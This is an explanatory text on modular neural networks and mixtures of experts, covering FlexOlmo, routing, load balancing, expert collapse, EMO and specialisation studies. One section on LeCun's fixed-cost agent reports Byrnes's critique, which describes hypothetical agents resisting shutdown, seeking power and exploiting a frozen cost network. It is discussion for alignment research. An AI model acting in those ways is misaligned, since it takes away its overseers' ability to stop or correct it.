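The last stage of Branch-Train-MiX needs all the data in one place, but a hospital or a newspaper may be unwilling or legally unable to hand over its data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo*, a mixture of experts, for this situation. Each owner trains an expert privately and shares only the expert's parameters.

The experts have to work together although they are never trained together. Shi and colleagues first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on general web text. Each data owner takes a copy and builds a small mixture with two experts, both of which start out as the public model's feedforward parts. The owner keeps one expert and the attention frozen and trains only the other expert, which learns to work alongside the frozen one. Since every owner uses the same frozen model as an anchor, the experts also become compatible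 with each other. In a test with four experts, omitting this step lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8, close to the public model's 36.9.

The owners build the router piece by piece as well. A router in this kind of model stores one list of numbers, rᵢ, for each expert and scores the expert on a token by

score = rᵢ · x

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means that the token resembles the expert's material. Each owner gets a first version of rᵢ by running sample documents through a separate network that turns text into such a list, and averaging the results. Training then adjusts rᵢ together with the expert, while the public expert's list stays frozen. To assemble the full router, someone only has to stack the lists.

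Each private expert has learned when to take over from the public expert but has never been compared with the other private ones. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a small amount from every private expert's score, so that it has to exceed the public expert's score by a margin. They can also briefly adjust the finished router on public documents that resemble the private data.

With that adjustment, the four-expert model scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts with unrestricted access to all the data scored 46.3 with the same amount of training computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data apart therefore reduced performance moderately. With eight experts and a wider set of tests, the combined model scored 52.4, against 42.4 for the public model. The code expert alone did better on coding, scoring 21.0 against the combined model's 17.2, but it was poor at most other things.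 The combined model also takes a lot of computation to run, because it uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters for each token.

An owner can withdraw by having the expert and its list in the router deleted, without any retraining. Training on the private data changed only those parameters, so the remaining ones contain nothing learned directly from it. This isn't possible with Branch-Train-MiX, because its last stage trains the shared attention on everyone's data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

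After its news data is withdrawn, however, a model can still write news using what it learned elsewhere. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing without a news expert, compared with 80.7 for the full model. Other methods aim to remove the ability itself, such as gradient routing, which controls which parameters each kind of training data may change.

An owner may also worry that someone could recover private documents from the shared parameters. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and checking whether they reproduced the continuations. The public model, which had not trained on that data, did so for 0.1% of the documents, compared with 1.6% for a full model trained on the data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend a training method with a formal privacy guarantee.

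### An agent with a fixed cost module

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed fixed roles for the modules of a complete autonomous agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper he presents as a vision, not a finished technical work. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor data. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts what would happen after each one. The cost module rates how bad each predicted state is with a single number. Short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

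The agent acts by searching for the plan with the lowest predicted cost:

choose actions a₀, a₁, … to minimise Σₜ C(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, W is the world model and C is the cost module. Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife across the room, and C gives a high cost to blades near people. If the direct route passes someone, the world model predicts this, the total cost of that route goes up and the search selects a detour. The robot takes the first step and then plans again.

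The cost module consists of an intrinsic cost, which engineers hard-wire and training can't change, and a trainable critic, which predicts the intrinsic cost of situations further ahead. LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to keep the agent's behaviour from drifting in a bad direction. Because the agent does only what its search selects, whoever writes the cost should be able to control the agent. LeCun's lecture slides (2024) summarise the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says language models rely on fine-tuning for control and safety.

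In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes disputes the claim. He accepts that such an agent might be controllable, but only if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost, which he says nobody knows how to do. LeCun's paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that wants to avoid a flat battery has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from recharging. Byrnes thinks removing these drives would not be enough, because almost any goal gives an agent some reason to seek power and avoid being switched off.

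LeCun also suggests social drives, such as a low cost when people nearby are happy. But no engineer can write a formula for happiness from camera pixels. Byrnes supposes that developers would train a network on scenes labelled by people, then freeze it inside the cost module. The actor would search for whatever this network scores best, which might include people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, or a video with odd textures that happen to trigger the network. Freezing the network keeps its mistakes in place while the agent searches for ways to exploit them. The critic has a similar problem, since it has to judge plans unlike anything in its training.

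The cost is also less fixed than it sounds. In LeCun's paper, the configurator can modulate the intrinsic cost for different situations, and Meta AI acknowledged that how to build and train the configurator was still undecided. The cost module also takes its input from perception and the world model, which continue to learn. If they start to represent a person differently, a frozen cost module may no longer recognise one.

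LeCun has kept to this position since leaving Meta for a new company, AMI Labs, which lists controllable and safe systems among its aims. Slides by LeCun (2026) from April still present a modular architecture as the long-term vision, with a search for actions "subject to safety guardrails", and describe AMI Labs' agents as planning with a world model. In a lecture that month, reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that acting without being able to predict the consequences is a very bad and possibly dangerous way for a system to act. In October, after several security incidents involving AI agents, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that these had mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported the remarks in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026).

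Prediction helps prevent accidents in which an agent causes harm it didn't foresee. Byrnes's objection is about an agent that foresees the outcome correctly but whose cost module scores it wrongly. A better world model would make such an agent more effective at pursuing the wrong thing. The fixed cost module gives engineers a definite place to work on this problem, which is an advantage over a monolithic agent, but they still have to work out how the module should score outcomes.

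### What it costs to choose roles by hand

The same difficulty affects every form of fixed assignment. Ruder and colleagues note in their survey *Modular Deep Learning* that fixed routing assumes the designer knows in advance what each module should specialise in and which modules each task needs.

For neural module networks, this knowledge also has to cover the language of the questions. The rules of Andreas and colleagues turned "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" into the same program, although the right answers are "kite" and "kites". To compensate, they added an ordinary network that reads the whole question, so part of the answer bypasses the modules. Berlot-Attwell reports that the parser introduced spurious elements into roughly 10–20% of the questions about photographs. The parser did worse on longer questions. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) reports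 that it failed on many of them and produced a default program, so the network did not reflect the question's structure. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?", none of the pieces the parser produced included the cylinder.

*Learning to Reason* (2017) proposes training a network to write the programs instead. Ordinary gradient descent can't train the choice of program, for the same reason it can't train hard routing. Trial-and-error learning can, but according to Berlot-Attwell it lowered accuracy by 4% on one set of questions and 14% on another. The better results came from first training the network to imitate programs from an expert parser, so the method still relied on human knowledge, now through the parser's examples.

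Dividing by subject avoids the need for programs, but the labels can be ambiguous. A tutorial on statistics in Python could count as mathematics, code or education. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) criticise FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX for relying on subject labels, which they argue are hard to obtain for all of a model's training data and bring in human biases. They also argue that fixed subjects make it difficult to apply a model to new ones. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' results show how much subjects overlap. Training on mathematics alone nearly doubled a model's score on one coding test, from 12.8 to 25.0. In the finished model, the router sent much of the school mathematics to the code and general experts.

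New tasks may also fit none of the existing modules. In the original module networks, a module for wolves has to be trained from scratch even if the dog module is excellent, because the two share no parameters. *Learning to Reason* avoids this with a single find module that takes the word as an input, but its module names are less informative. A question may also need an operation that nobody included. For questions about text, Subramanian and colleagues tried adding a module that extracts the answer directly. It can handle questions outside the designer's list, but its output doesn't show how the answer was reached, and the other modules get no training from the questions it answers.

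Leaving the roles to training avoids these drawbacks but has others. Ruder and colleagues list unstable training, overfitting and collapse, in which some modules go unused, and report that learned routing has often done worse than fixed routing. This supports fixed assignment, though not necessarily the designer's choice of roles. Sukhbaatar and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which Roller and colleagues assigned tokens to experts using a fixed random table. It worked surprisingly well, although the table contained no knowledge of language. Some of the advantage of fixed routing may therefore come from each expert doing the same part of the work throughout training.

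## The case for letting training assign the roles

Roller and colleagues' random table suggests that modules benefit from a consistent role even if it is poorly chosen. Supporters of learned assignment go further. They start with modules that have no preset roles, add some pressure to specialise, and let training divide the work.

Letting training assign the roles avoids ambiguous subject labels and leaves room for a division that no person would think of, which may be the best one for the network. Ruder and colleagues cite work by Ponti and colleagues in which learned routing sometimes beat an expert's choice of modules, even on tasks that researchers had built from a known list of skills. But a design must supply some pressure to divide the work, and designs differ mainly in how they do this. Without that pressure, two modules in the toy task with addition and multiplication could share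 every case and still get every answer right.

### How a mixture of experts routes a token

In a mixture of experts, the most common design, n small feedforward networks, E₁ to Eₙ, replace the feedforward part of a transformer layer. As in FlexOlmo, x is the token's list of numbers and rᵢ is the router's list for expert i, but here all the lists and all the experts train together from the start. The layer computes

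sᵢ = rᵢ · x

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

y = Σ wᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest pᵢ

The second line, the softmax function, turns the scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. Each weight wᵢ is pᵢ divided by the total probability of the k chosen experts.

Suppose there are four experts, k is 2, and a token gets the scores in the table.

| Expert | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Weight |
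|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | Not run |
| 4 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | Not run |

Experts 1 and 2 run. If their outputs begin with 2 and 10 respectively, the layer's output begins with 0.27 × 2 + 0.73 × 10, or about 7.8. Designs differ in the details. For example, Wang and colleagues use the probabilities 0.24 and 0.64 directly as weights and add the output of a shared expert that runs on every token.

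The weights also determine which experts learn from the token. Experts 3 and 4 learn nothing from it, like the unused module in the toy task. Expert 2 gets a larger share of the gradient than expert 1, because its weight is larger. The router learns too, since changing the scores changes the weights of the two experts that ran.

Nothing in these equations makes the router use all the experts. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), routers without further measures usually send tokens to only a small subset, and only that subset learns. Designers therefore add a load-balancing penalty:

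total loss = prediction error + α n Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability it gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Both fᵢ and Pᵢ are computed over a batch, the set of examples that training processes before each update. Suppose there are four experts again, but each token goes to only one. If the tokens and probabilities are evenly divided, n Σ fᵢPᵢ is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If expert 1 gets 70% of the tokens with an average probability of 0.55, and the others get 10% and 0.15 each, the value is 4 × (0.7 × 0.55 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.15) = 1.72. It approaches 4 if expert 1 gets all the tokens and nearly all the probability. The count fᵢ changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, but Pᵢ changes smoothly. Since fᵢ multiplies Pᵢ, the penalty pushes hardest against the probability of the busiest expert.

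The penalty originally used the square of the coefficient of variation, a measure of how unequal the experts' loads are (Shazeer et al., *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, 2017). Shazeer and colleagues also started the network with roughly equal loads so that no machine would run out of memory before the penalty took effect. Load balancing has had this second purpose of suiting the hardware ever since, because large models keep their experts on different chips and an overloaded chip delays the rest. Li points out that the two purposes can conflict, because the hardware works best with an even load while the model may need its experts to specialise unevenly. If α is too large, the penalty interferes with learning language.

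The penalty may also blur the differences between experts. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) reports that the penalty sends gradients to the router's list for every expert, including those the router didn't choose, and makes the lists nearly three times more similar. Loss-Free Balancing is an alternative that avoids these gradients. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes it as adding a number bᵢ to each expert's score before the top-k choice, with bᵢ lowered for overloaded experts and raised for underused ones. In the worked example, a bᵢ of −1.5 for expert 1 would lower its score to −0.5, and the token would go to expert 4 instead.

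### How an early lead grows

Learned assignment is difficult to train because the router and the modules change at the same time. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. At first every module is close to random, so the router has no sound basis for choosing between them. But a module can't become good at anything until the router sends it a consistent kind of example. Slowing the router's learning or starting with easy examples can help, but neither works in every case.

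Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate collapse with points that lie along two straight lines and three modules that can each fit one line. Ideally, one module would learn the first line and another the second. But if one module happens to start closer to the data than the others, the router sends it almost all the points. Training improves that module, which makes the router even more likely to select it. The module ends up with a compromise that fits neither line well but is still better than the two untrained modules. Because the router correctly selects the best module at the moment, it is unlikely to try the others for long enough to make them useful.

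Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces this feedback to a single equation for two experts. Each time the router chooses an expert, that expert's score rises in proportion to a. Both scores also decay at a rate γ. A softmax turns them into probabilities, with a temperature T that makes the choice more decisive when it is low. On average, the lead y of expert 1 over expert 2 changes at the rate

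dy/dt = a tanh(y / 2T) − γy

The first term, a times the difference between the two experts' probabilities, increases the lead, while the second term pulls it back towards zero. If a is less than 2γT, every lead shrinks and the experts end up equal. Above that threshold, even a tiny lead grows. With T = 1 and γ = 0.1, for example, the threshold is 0.2. If a is 0.4, a lead of 1 grows at a rate of about 0.08, and the growth stops when expert 1 receives about 98% of the tokens.

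Neither expert is better than the other in this model, which shows that feedback alone can cause collapse. Many other factors influence real training, so the equation can't predict when a particular language model will collapse. Kiselev also trained a small network with a built-in bias towards one of its two experts. A weak load-balancing penalty barely affected the collapse, but above a certain strength it spread the load much more evenly, and the prediction error also fell.

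Once the router neglects an expert, recovery can be slow even if the expert would now be useful. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, derive the rate for two experts:

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² g

Here p is the neglected expert's probability, and g measures the advantage of using that expert over the other. At p = 0.01, recovery is more than 600 times slower than at p = 0.5 for the same g. An expert that starts at 0.1% needs about ten times as long to recover as one that starts at 1%. With more experts, recovery can be faster, depending on how the others share the work. The neglected expert's parameters also change slowly, because their gradient is proportional to p. Top-k routing can make the problem worse, because an expert outside the top k gets no gradient from the prediction error.

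A router with too much freedom can overfit. Suppose three modules multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8, and the router may apply up to three of them in a row. It can then produce many slopes and use a separate one for each small group of data points, so it will fit the noise in the training data and do badly on new data. Rosenbaum and colleagues call this the flexibility dilemma, with collapse at one extreme and overfitting at the other.

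Their own results were discouraging for learned assignment. On an image task, a single router that saw only the network's activity, and no task label, did no better than chance. Separate routers for each layer helped, but the resulting networks still ended up about 30% below those whose routers received task labels. These routers made all-or-nothing choices, learned mainly by trial and error. Today's mixtures of experts blend the outputs of the chosen experts, which gives the router a gradient, and balance the load across experts. *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (2026) followed the training of two such language models, OLMoE-1B-7B and OpenMoE-8B. In both, the load evened out early, the experts then specialised while routing was stable, and the load became less even again towards the end.

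### Balanced overall, specialised for each text

Load balancing can prevent specialisation if training enforces it over too few texts. Training systems usually split each batch into micro-batches on different machines and calculate the load-balancing penalty separately for each micro-batch, which may contain very few texts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that the penalty then pushes the router to spread even a single piece of computer code over all the experts, so no expert can specialise in code. Ruder and colleagues describe a related problem, where several modules may have to learn the same concept.

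Qiu and colleagues instead counted how often the router used each expert across the whole batch. If a batch contains equal amounts of code and law, the router can then send all the code to experts 1 and 2 and all the law to experts 3 and 4 while keeping the total load even. In language models with up to 42.8 billion parameters, this change improved both text prediction and scores on other tasks. Xu and colleagues note more generally that total load can be balanced even when the router concentrates each input on a few experts.

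### Competition without a separate router

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, build both requirements into the training of image classifiers. Each picture should use one module, and all the pictures together should use every module. Their method, Sparse Competitive Modules, has no separate router. They divide an ordinary layer into blocks of neurons, and the block that responds most strongly to a picture handles it. The strength of the response is the module's activation energy:

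energyₖ(x) = ‖hₖ(x)‖

Here hₖ(x) is the list of the neurons' activities in module k, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of their squares. A module of two neurons with activities 3 and 4, for example, has an energy of 5. A softmax turns the energies into probabilities, q(x). The network keeps the output of the module with the highest energy and sets the others to zero.

To produce specialisation, Rossigneux and Haroun add two terms to the usual classification error:

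total loss = classification error + α [average of H(q(x)) − H(q̄)]

H is entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. For four modules, it is 0 if one module has all the probability and about 1.39 if all four are equal. The first entropy term is low when the network chooses confidently for each picture. The second is minus the entropy of q̄, the average of the probabilities over a batch, so it is low when the modules are used evenly. Confidently sending every picture to module 1 makes only the first term low, while giving all four modules equal probability for every picture makes only the second low. Both are low when the network makes a clear choice for each picture and chooses different modules for different pictures.

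The class labels affect only the classification error, so the two entropy terms don't require dogs to be grouped together. Within the layer, the classification error changes only the selected module, but the entropy terms depend on all the energies before the final choice, so they can also raise the response of an unused module. In the full version, training also adjusts the modules' sizes, so it helps decide where their boundaries lie as well as what they do. The neurons lie on a ring, the modules have soft edges, and their total width is fixed, so one module can grow only if others shrink.

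Rossigneux and Haroun tested four modules in one layer of a small network on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. The network reached 57.8% accuracy, and an ordinary network reached 58.8%. The choice of module carried about 18 times as much information about a picture's class as the most active block in the ordinary network. Classes from the same broad group shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance, and the groups that emerged included dogs and vehicles. In new networks trained with more modules, the groups tended to divide into smaller ones. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in the four-module network, 28% also shared one in the eight-module network, about twice the chance rate.

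With four modules, Sparse Competitive Modules and a version with a learned router and load balancing were about equally accurate. With 16, the learned-router version fell to 51.0%, compared with 56.8% for Sparse Competitive Modules. This is a good result for the new method on this small network, but it doesn't show that learned routers generally fail with many modules, since large language models use them with hundreds of experts.

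The ablation results are more mixed. Switching off a module in one layer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.4 points on the classes that mainly used it, and by 11.4 points on the others. But switching off the corresponding blocks in the ordinary network produced almost the same gap, with losses of 32.2 and 21.6 points. The next layer gave clearer evidence of specialisation, with a gap of 18.2 points compared with 6.8 for the ordinary network.

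The experiment also shows that modules can specialise without being able to work alone. Rossigneux and Haroun trained another version with the same entropy terms but left all the modules on. The modules' energies still came to match the classes, so the modules looked specialised. However, they did not work reliably when the researchers ran only the most active one for each picture, because each had learned to rely on the others. Networks trained with one active module had the opposite problem. In one test, switching on all four modules lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5%. To produce modules that work alone, training has to make them do without each other as well as make them different.

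Rossigneux and Haroun found similar specialisation in two other kinds of image network, but they divided only one to three layers and didn't test language models. The method may not transfer easily to those. Its two entropy terms together reward mutual information between inputs and modules, which means that knowing one makes the other easier to predict. ModuleFormer, a 2023 language model, used a similar objective for tokens and experts. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer and found it no better than an ordinary mixture of experts, and its performance got much worse when they kept fewer than 40% of the experts. One possible reason is that a photograph is a complete example with a subject, whereas a token such as "the" could come from a text about anything.

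### One pool of experts for each document

EMO, the language model that Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses the document for context that a single token lacks. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so EMO makes them share a pool of experts. Ruder and colleagues had earlier described simpler versions of this idea for machine translation, in which all the tokens of a sentence or task go to the same experts.

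In each layer, the router first calculates the probabilities pₜ for every token t in the document, as in an ordinary mixture of experts. It then averages them over the document's T tokens and keeps the highest d experts as the pool:

pool = the d experts with the highest values of (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

For each token, the router sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and chooses the top k as usual. Suppose the token from the earlier example is in a document whose pool is experts 2, 3 and 4. Expert 1 had the second-highest probability for that token but is outside the pool, so the token goes to experts 2 and 4. A different document may have expert 1 in its pool.

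Restricting each document to its own pool of experts tends to lead training to group experts by subject. A document about programming can use only its own pool, so that pool has to contain whatever the model needs for programming. When d equals k, every token in a document uses the same experts, which leaves little flexibility. When d equals the total number of experts, there is no restriction and the model is an ordinary mixture of experts.

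Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with a fixed pool size came to depend on that size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, a model trained with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6 when run with 32, but only 29.6 with eight and 33.6 with all 128. So they drew the pool size at random for each document, from k to 128. The scores rose to 37.0 with 32 experts, 33.7 with eight and 38.1 with all 128.

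Wang and colleagues initially calculated the load-balancing penalty over a few documents at a time. This pushed each document's tokens to spread over all the experts, while the pool restricted them to a subset, and training became unstable. They solved this by calculating the penalty over many documents, as Qiu and colleagues had done, so the model could use all its experts evenly across the collection but only some of them in any one document.

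The final model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that is always on, and each token uses eight. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion in a final phase. They also trained a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture and data to isolate the effect of the pools. The table shows the scores of the two complete models.

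| Test | EMO | Standard mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine multiple-choice tests | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| Average of five tests with written answers | 57.9 | 59.7 |
| MMLU | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 12.0 | 13.9 |

Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matching, which is roughly right. But the standard model does slightly better on four of the five rows, so the pools may reduce performance a little when someone uses the whole model.

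EMO's benefit appears when someone uses only part of the model. To make a smaller model for biology, for example, Wang and colleagues ran EMO on a few biology questions, ranked the experts in each layer by their average probability and kept only the highest-ranked ones. Across the subjects in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, EMO's score fell by about 1 point with 25% of the experts and about 3 points with 12.5%. The standard model's score fell by about 10 and 15 points, respectively, and a more elaborate way of selecting experts did not solve the problem. With only eight experts per layer, the standard model answered some school mathematics problems with long strings of repeated numbers, while EMO still wrote coherent, though not always correct, solutions.

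In experiments with 130 billion training tokens, EMO's subsets of 32 and eight experts also did at least as well overall as models of the same size trained from scratch. The exception was "Other", a catch-all category of exam questions, on which the subsets did worse. Wang and colleagues leave this category out of their averages because it isn't a specific subject. Leaving it out is reasonable for a test of subject specialists, but it means that the losses of 1 and 3 points apply only to users who know what subject they need.

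The pools can be added late in training. Wang and colleagues took a standard model that had been trained on 1 trillion tokens and trained it with pools for the last 50 billion. Reducing this model to 32 experts lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, from 42.3 to 38.8. The same reduction lowered EMO's score by 1.4 points and the standard model's by about 10. Much of the benefit therefore came from less than 5% of the training, so adding pools to existing models could be practical.

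EMO's groups of experts correspond to recognisable subjects, such as health, news reporting, and American politics. Wang and colleagues compared which experts EMO and a standard mixture of experts used for 24 kinds of web document. The standard model used similar experts for most pairs of subjects, while EMO used clearly different ones, especially in its later layers. *RouterInterp* (2026) also found, for text from 16 sources, that routing in ordinary mixtures of experts follows subject only weakly.

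The part of EMO that can work alone is a group of experts. A user defines the group after training by deciding how many experts to keep and which examples to select them with. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues trained one group of 32 experts further and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but didn't do as well as the group on its own.

### Document boundaries as a human choice

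Wang and colleagues present EMO as free of human-defined priors, meaning assumptions that people build in before training. They also call document boundaries a "weak supervisory signal", which is more accurate because people decide where a document begins and ends, and they usually write about one subject at a time. Shuffling the sentences of the training text across documents would keep the same tokens, but the boundaries would no longer group them by subject.

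Still, using document boundaries takes much less human judgement than labelling subjects. A boundary shows which tokens belong together without specifying what they have in common or how many subjects there are. Boundaries also handle mixed documents better than single labels do. A statistics tutorial in Python doesn't have to be labelled as either mathematics or code, because its pool can include experts the model uses for each. Some documents fit the assumption badly, such as a web page that combines football results, a recipe and a weather forecast. The random pool sizes should help, since a large pool leaves room for several subjects.

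Nearly all the designs that leave roles to training use load balancing, which builds in another human assumption, that the modules' jobs should be about equal in size. Rossigneux and Haroun acknowledge that their method assumes this for any sufficiently large batch. In a collection with a thousand documents about cooking for every one about beekeeping, an expert that handled only beekeeping would have far too little work, so the load-balancing penalty would push the router to give it something else as well.

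People also need human categories to use the modules. To extract a biology model from EMO, someone has to supply biology examples. But a single example was enough in some of Wang and colleagues' tests, and the person can choose the subject after training, which FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX don't allow.

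## Does training find a division that matches the task?

Learned assignment works only as well as the division of work that training finds. That division is hard to check in a language model. EMO's groups of experts look sensible, but nobody has a correct list of the jobs involved in understanding text to compare them with. Researchers have therefore turned to artificial tasks, where they write the rules and so know the perfect division.

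### Twenty thousand networks with a known answer

Mittal and colleagues, whose four designs range from a monolithic network to one in which the flag sets the weights, trained about 20,000 networks on tasks of this kind. In the simplest version, each rule c has two fixed numbers, α and β, and the correct output is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

For example, under a rule with α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs 3 and 4 give 2. The network receives the two inputs and the rule's number, and all rules are equally common. In other versions, suited to attention and recurrent networks, the rule can change from one position in a sequence to the next.

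The researchers varied the number of rules from 2 to 32. They always supplied as many modules as rules and gave all four designs roughly the same total number of parameters. Every training step used new examples, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorising.

They measured two kinds of failure separately. Collapse concerns how much use each module gets. If p(m) is module m's average share of the work, and R is the number of rules and of modules, then

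worst-case collapse = 1 − R × (the smallest p(m))

This is 0 when every module has an equal share and 1 when at least one module does nothing. Specialisation concerns how closely the choice of module follows the rule:

inverse mutual information = 1 − (1 / log R) × average of log [p(m, r) / (p(m) p(r))]

Here p(m, r) is the share of all the work in which module m handles rule r, and p(r) is how common rule r is. The fraction compares p(m, r) with what it would be if the choice of module ignored the rule. The average weights each pair of module and rule by p(m, r). The result is 0 when each rule has its own module and 1 when the rule doesn't affect the choice of module.

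Suppose there are four rules and four modules. Module 1 handles rule 1, module 2 handles rule 2, module 4 handles rules 3 and 4, and module 3 never runs. The modules' shares are 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2, so worst-case collapse is 1 − 4 × 0 = 1. For rule 1, the fraction is (1/4) / (1/4 × 1/4) = 4, and its logarithm to base 2 is 2. Rule 2 gives the same value. For each of rules 3 and 4, the fraction is (1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4) = 2, and its logarithm is 1. The average is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5, and log₂ 4 is 2, so inverse mutual information is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. The table compares this case with three others.

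| How four modules share four rules | Worst-case collapse | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| One module unused, one with two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module does everything | 1 | 1 |

A network can therefore avoid collapse completely and still have no division of labour, as in the third row. Mittal and colleagues also used a second measure of collapse and two more measures of specialisation. One of the specialisation measures is the distance between the network's division and the nearest one-to-one assignment. The other measures whether a module's share of the work rises and falls as the researchers make its rule more or less common.

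The design that used the true division performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. Learned routing generally beat the monolithic network, but often by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic network was about as good or sometimes better. Collapse and poor specialisation both increased with the number of rules, although a good division would have helped most when there were many rules.

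All four designs could in principle express the perfect solution, so the problem lay in training. Part of the problem was that the router received information it didn't need. When it received only the rule, which was all it needed, the network made clearly fewer errors than when it also received the numbers, but the modules were only marginally better specialised. The rest of the problem may come from the feedback that makes a module's early lead permanent.

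### What the study leaves open

These networks had no load balancing, which nearly every large mixture of experts uses and which Mittal and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy. Their task would suit it unusually well, because the rules were equally common and the correct division would therefore spread the load evenly. They also used soft routing and one set of generic training settings, so well-tuned systems might do better.

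Load balancing would probably have reduced collapse, but not necessarily produced specialisation. The entropy terms of Rossigneux and Haroun would also reward a clear choice for each input. But neither method uses the rules, so whether the modules end up matching them still depends on what else drives training.

Another reply is that a sentence can require grammar, facts and a sense of tone together, rather than one separate rule at a time, and some skills come up far more often than others. This makes a good division harder to find, because no flag marks which skill a token needs. It may also make a bad division less harmful, because if the skills overlap, there may be no single correct division, and an approximate one may bring most of the benefit. The study is therefore good evidence that gradient descent doesn't reliably find a clean division by itself, even in easy conditions, but much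 weaker evidence about how much a language model loses as a result.

### Two layouts that fit the same data

The modules in that study worked in parallel. When modules work in sequence, training also has to find the right connections between them. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it does. The pictures contain five scattered letters and digits, and the questions have the form "Is A left of B?". With 36 characters and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training data pairs each first character with only one second character. The network is trained on 144 questions, each with about 7,000 different pictures, and then tested on the others.

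The researchers built networks from three modules, one for each of the two characters and one for the relation between them. In the tree layout, the two character modules process the picture separately, and the relation module combines their outputs. In the chain layout, the modules form a line, and each passes its output to the next. The tree made almost no errors on the new pairs, while the chain did barely better than guessing. The chain had little difficulty when its training data included all the questions, so it was capable of answering them, but what it learned from fewer pairs didn't carry over to new ones.

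Four networks without this kind of structure were also tested. The best of them, MAC, had an average error of 13.7%, and another, FiLM, had 34.7%. So a modular network with the right connections did better than the general-purpose networks, but one with the wrong connections did worse. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favors the tree, because its designers gave it the best layout in advance. MAC succeeded in 3 of 15 runs, and Bahdanau and colleagues found that in those runs it had learned to use different units for the two characters, much as the tree does by design.

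They then let training choose between the tree and the chain. The network gave each layout a probability, averaged the layouts' answers in proportion to those probabilities, and adjusted the probabilities as it learned. They tried two types of module. In a "residual" module, the word from the question determines all the weights, whereas in a "find" module it only rescales the output of shared weights. The table shows averages over five runs on the hardest version.

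| Module type | Probability of the tree at the start | Probability at the end | Error on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 10% | 8% | 31.9% |
| Residual | 50% | 56% | 1.6% |
| Residual | 90% | 96% | 0.2% |
| Find | 10% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Find | 50% | 94% | 0.8% |
| Find | 90% | 100% | 0.4% |

The starting point mattered most. A network that began with a high probability of using the chain layout kept it and generalised badly, probably because both layouts can fit the training questions, so switching would do little to reduce the training error. More varied data didn't fully solve this. Even with 18 partners for each character, the find modules still ended up in a chain when the right layout started with a 10% probability. That starting probability is higher than would be likely in a more realistic task, which has a huge number of possible layouts.

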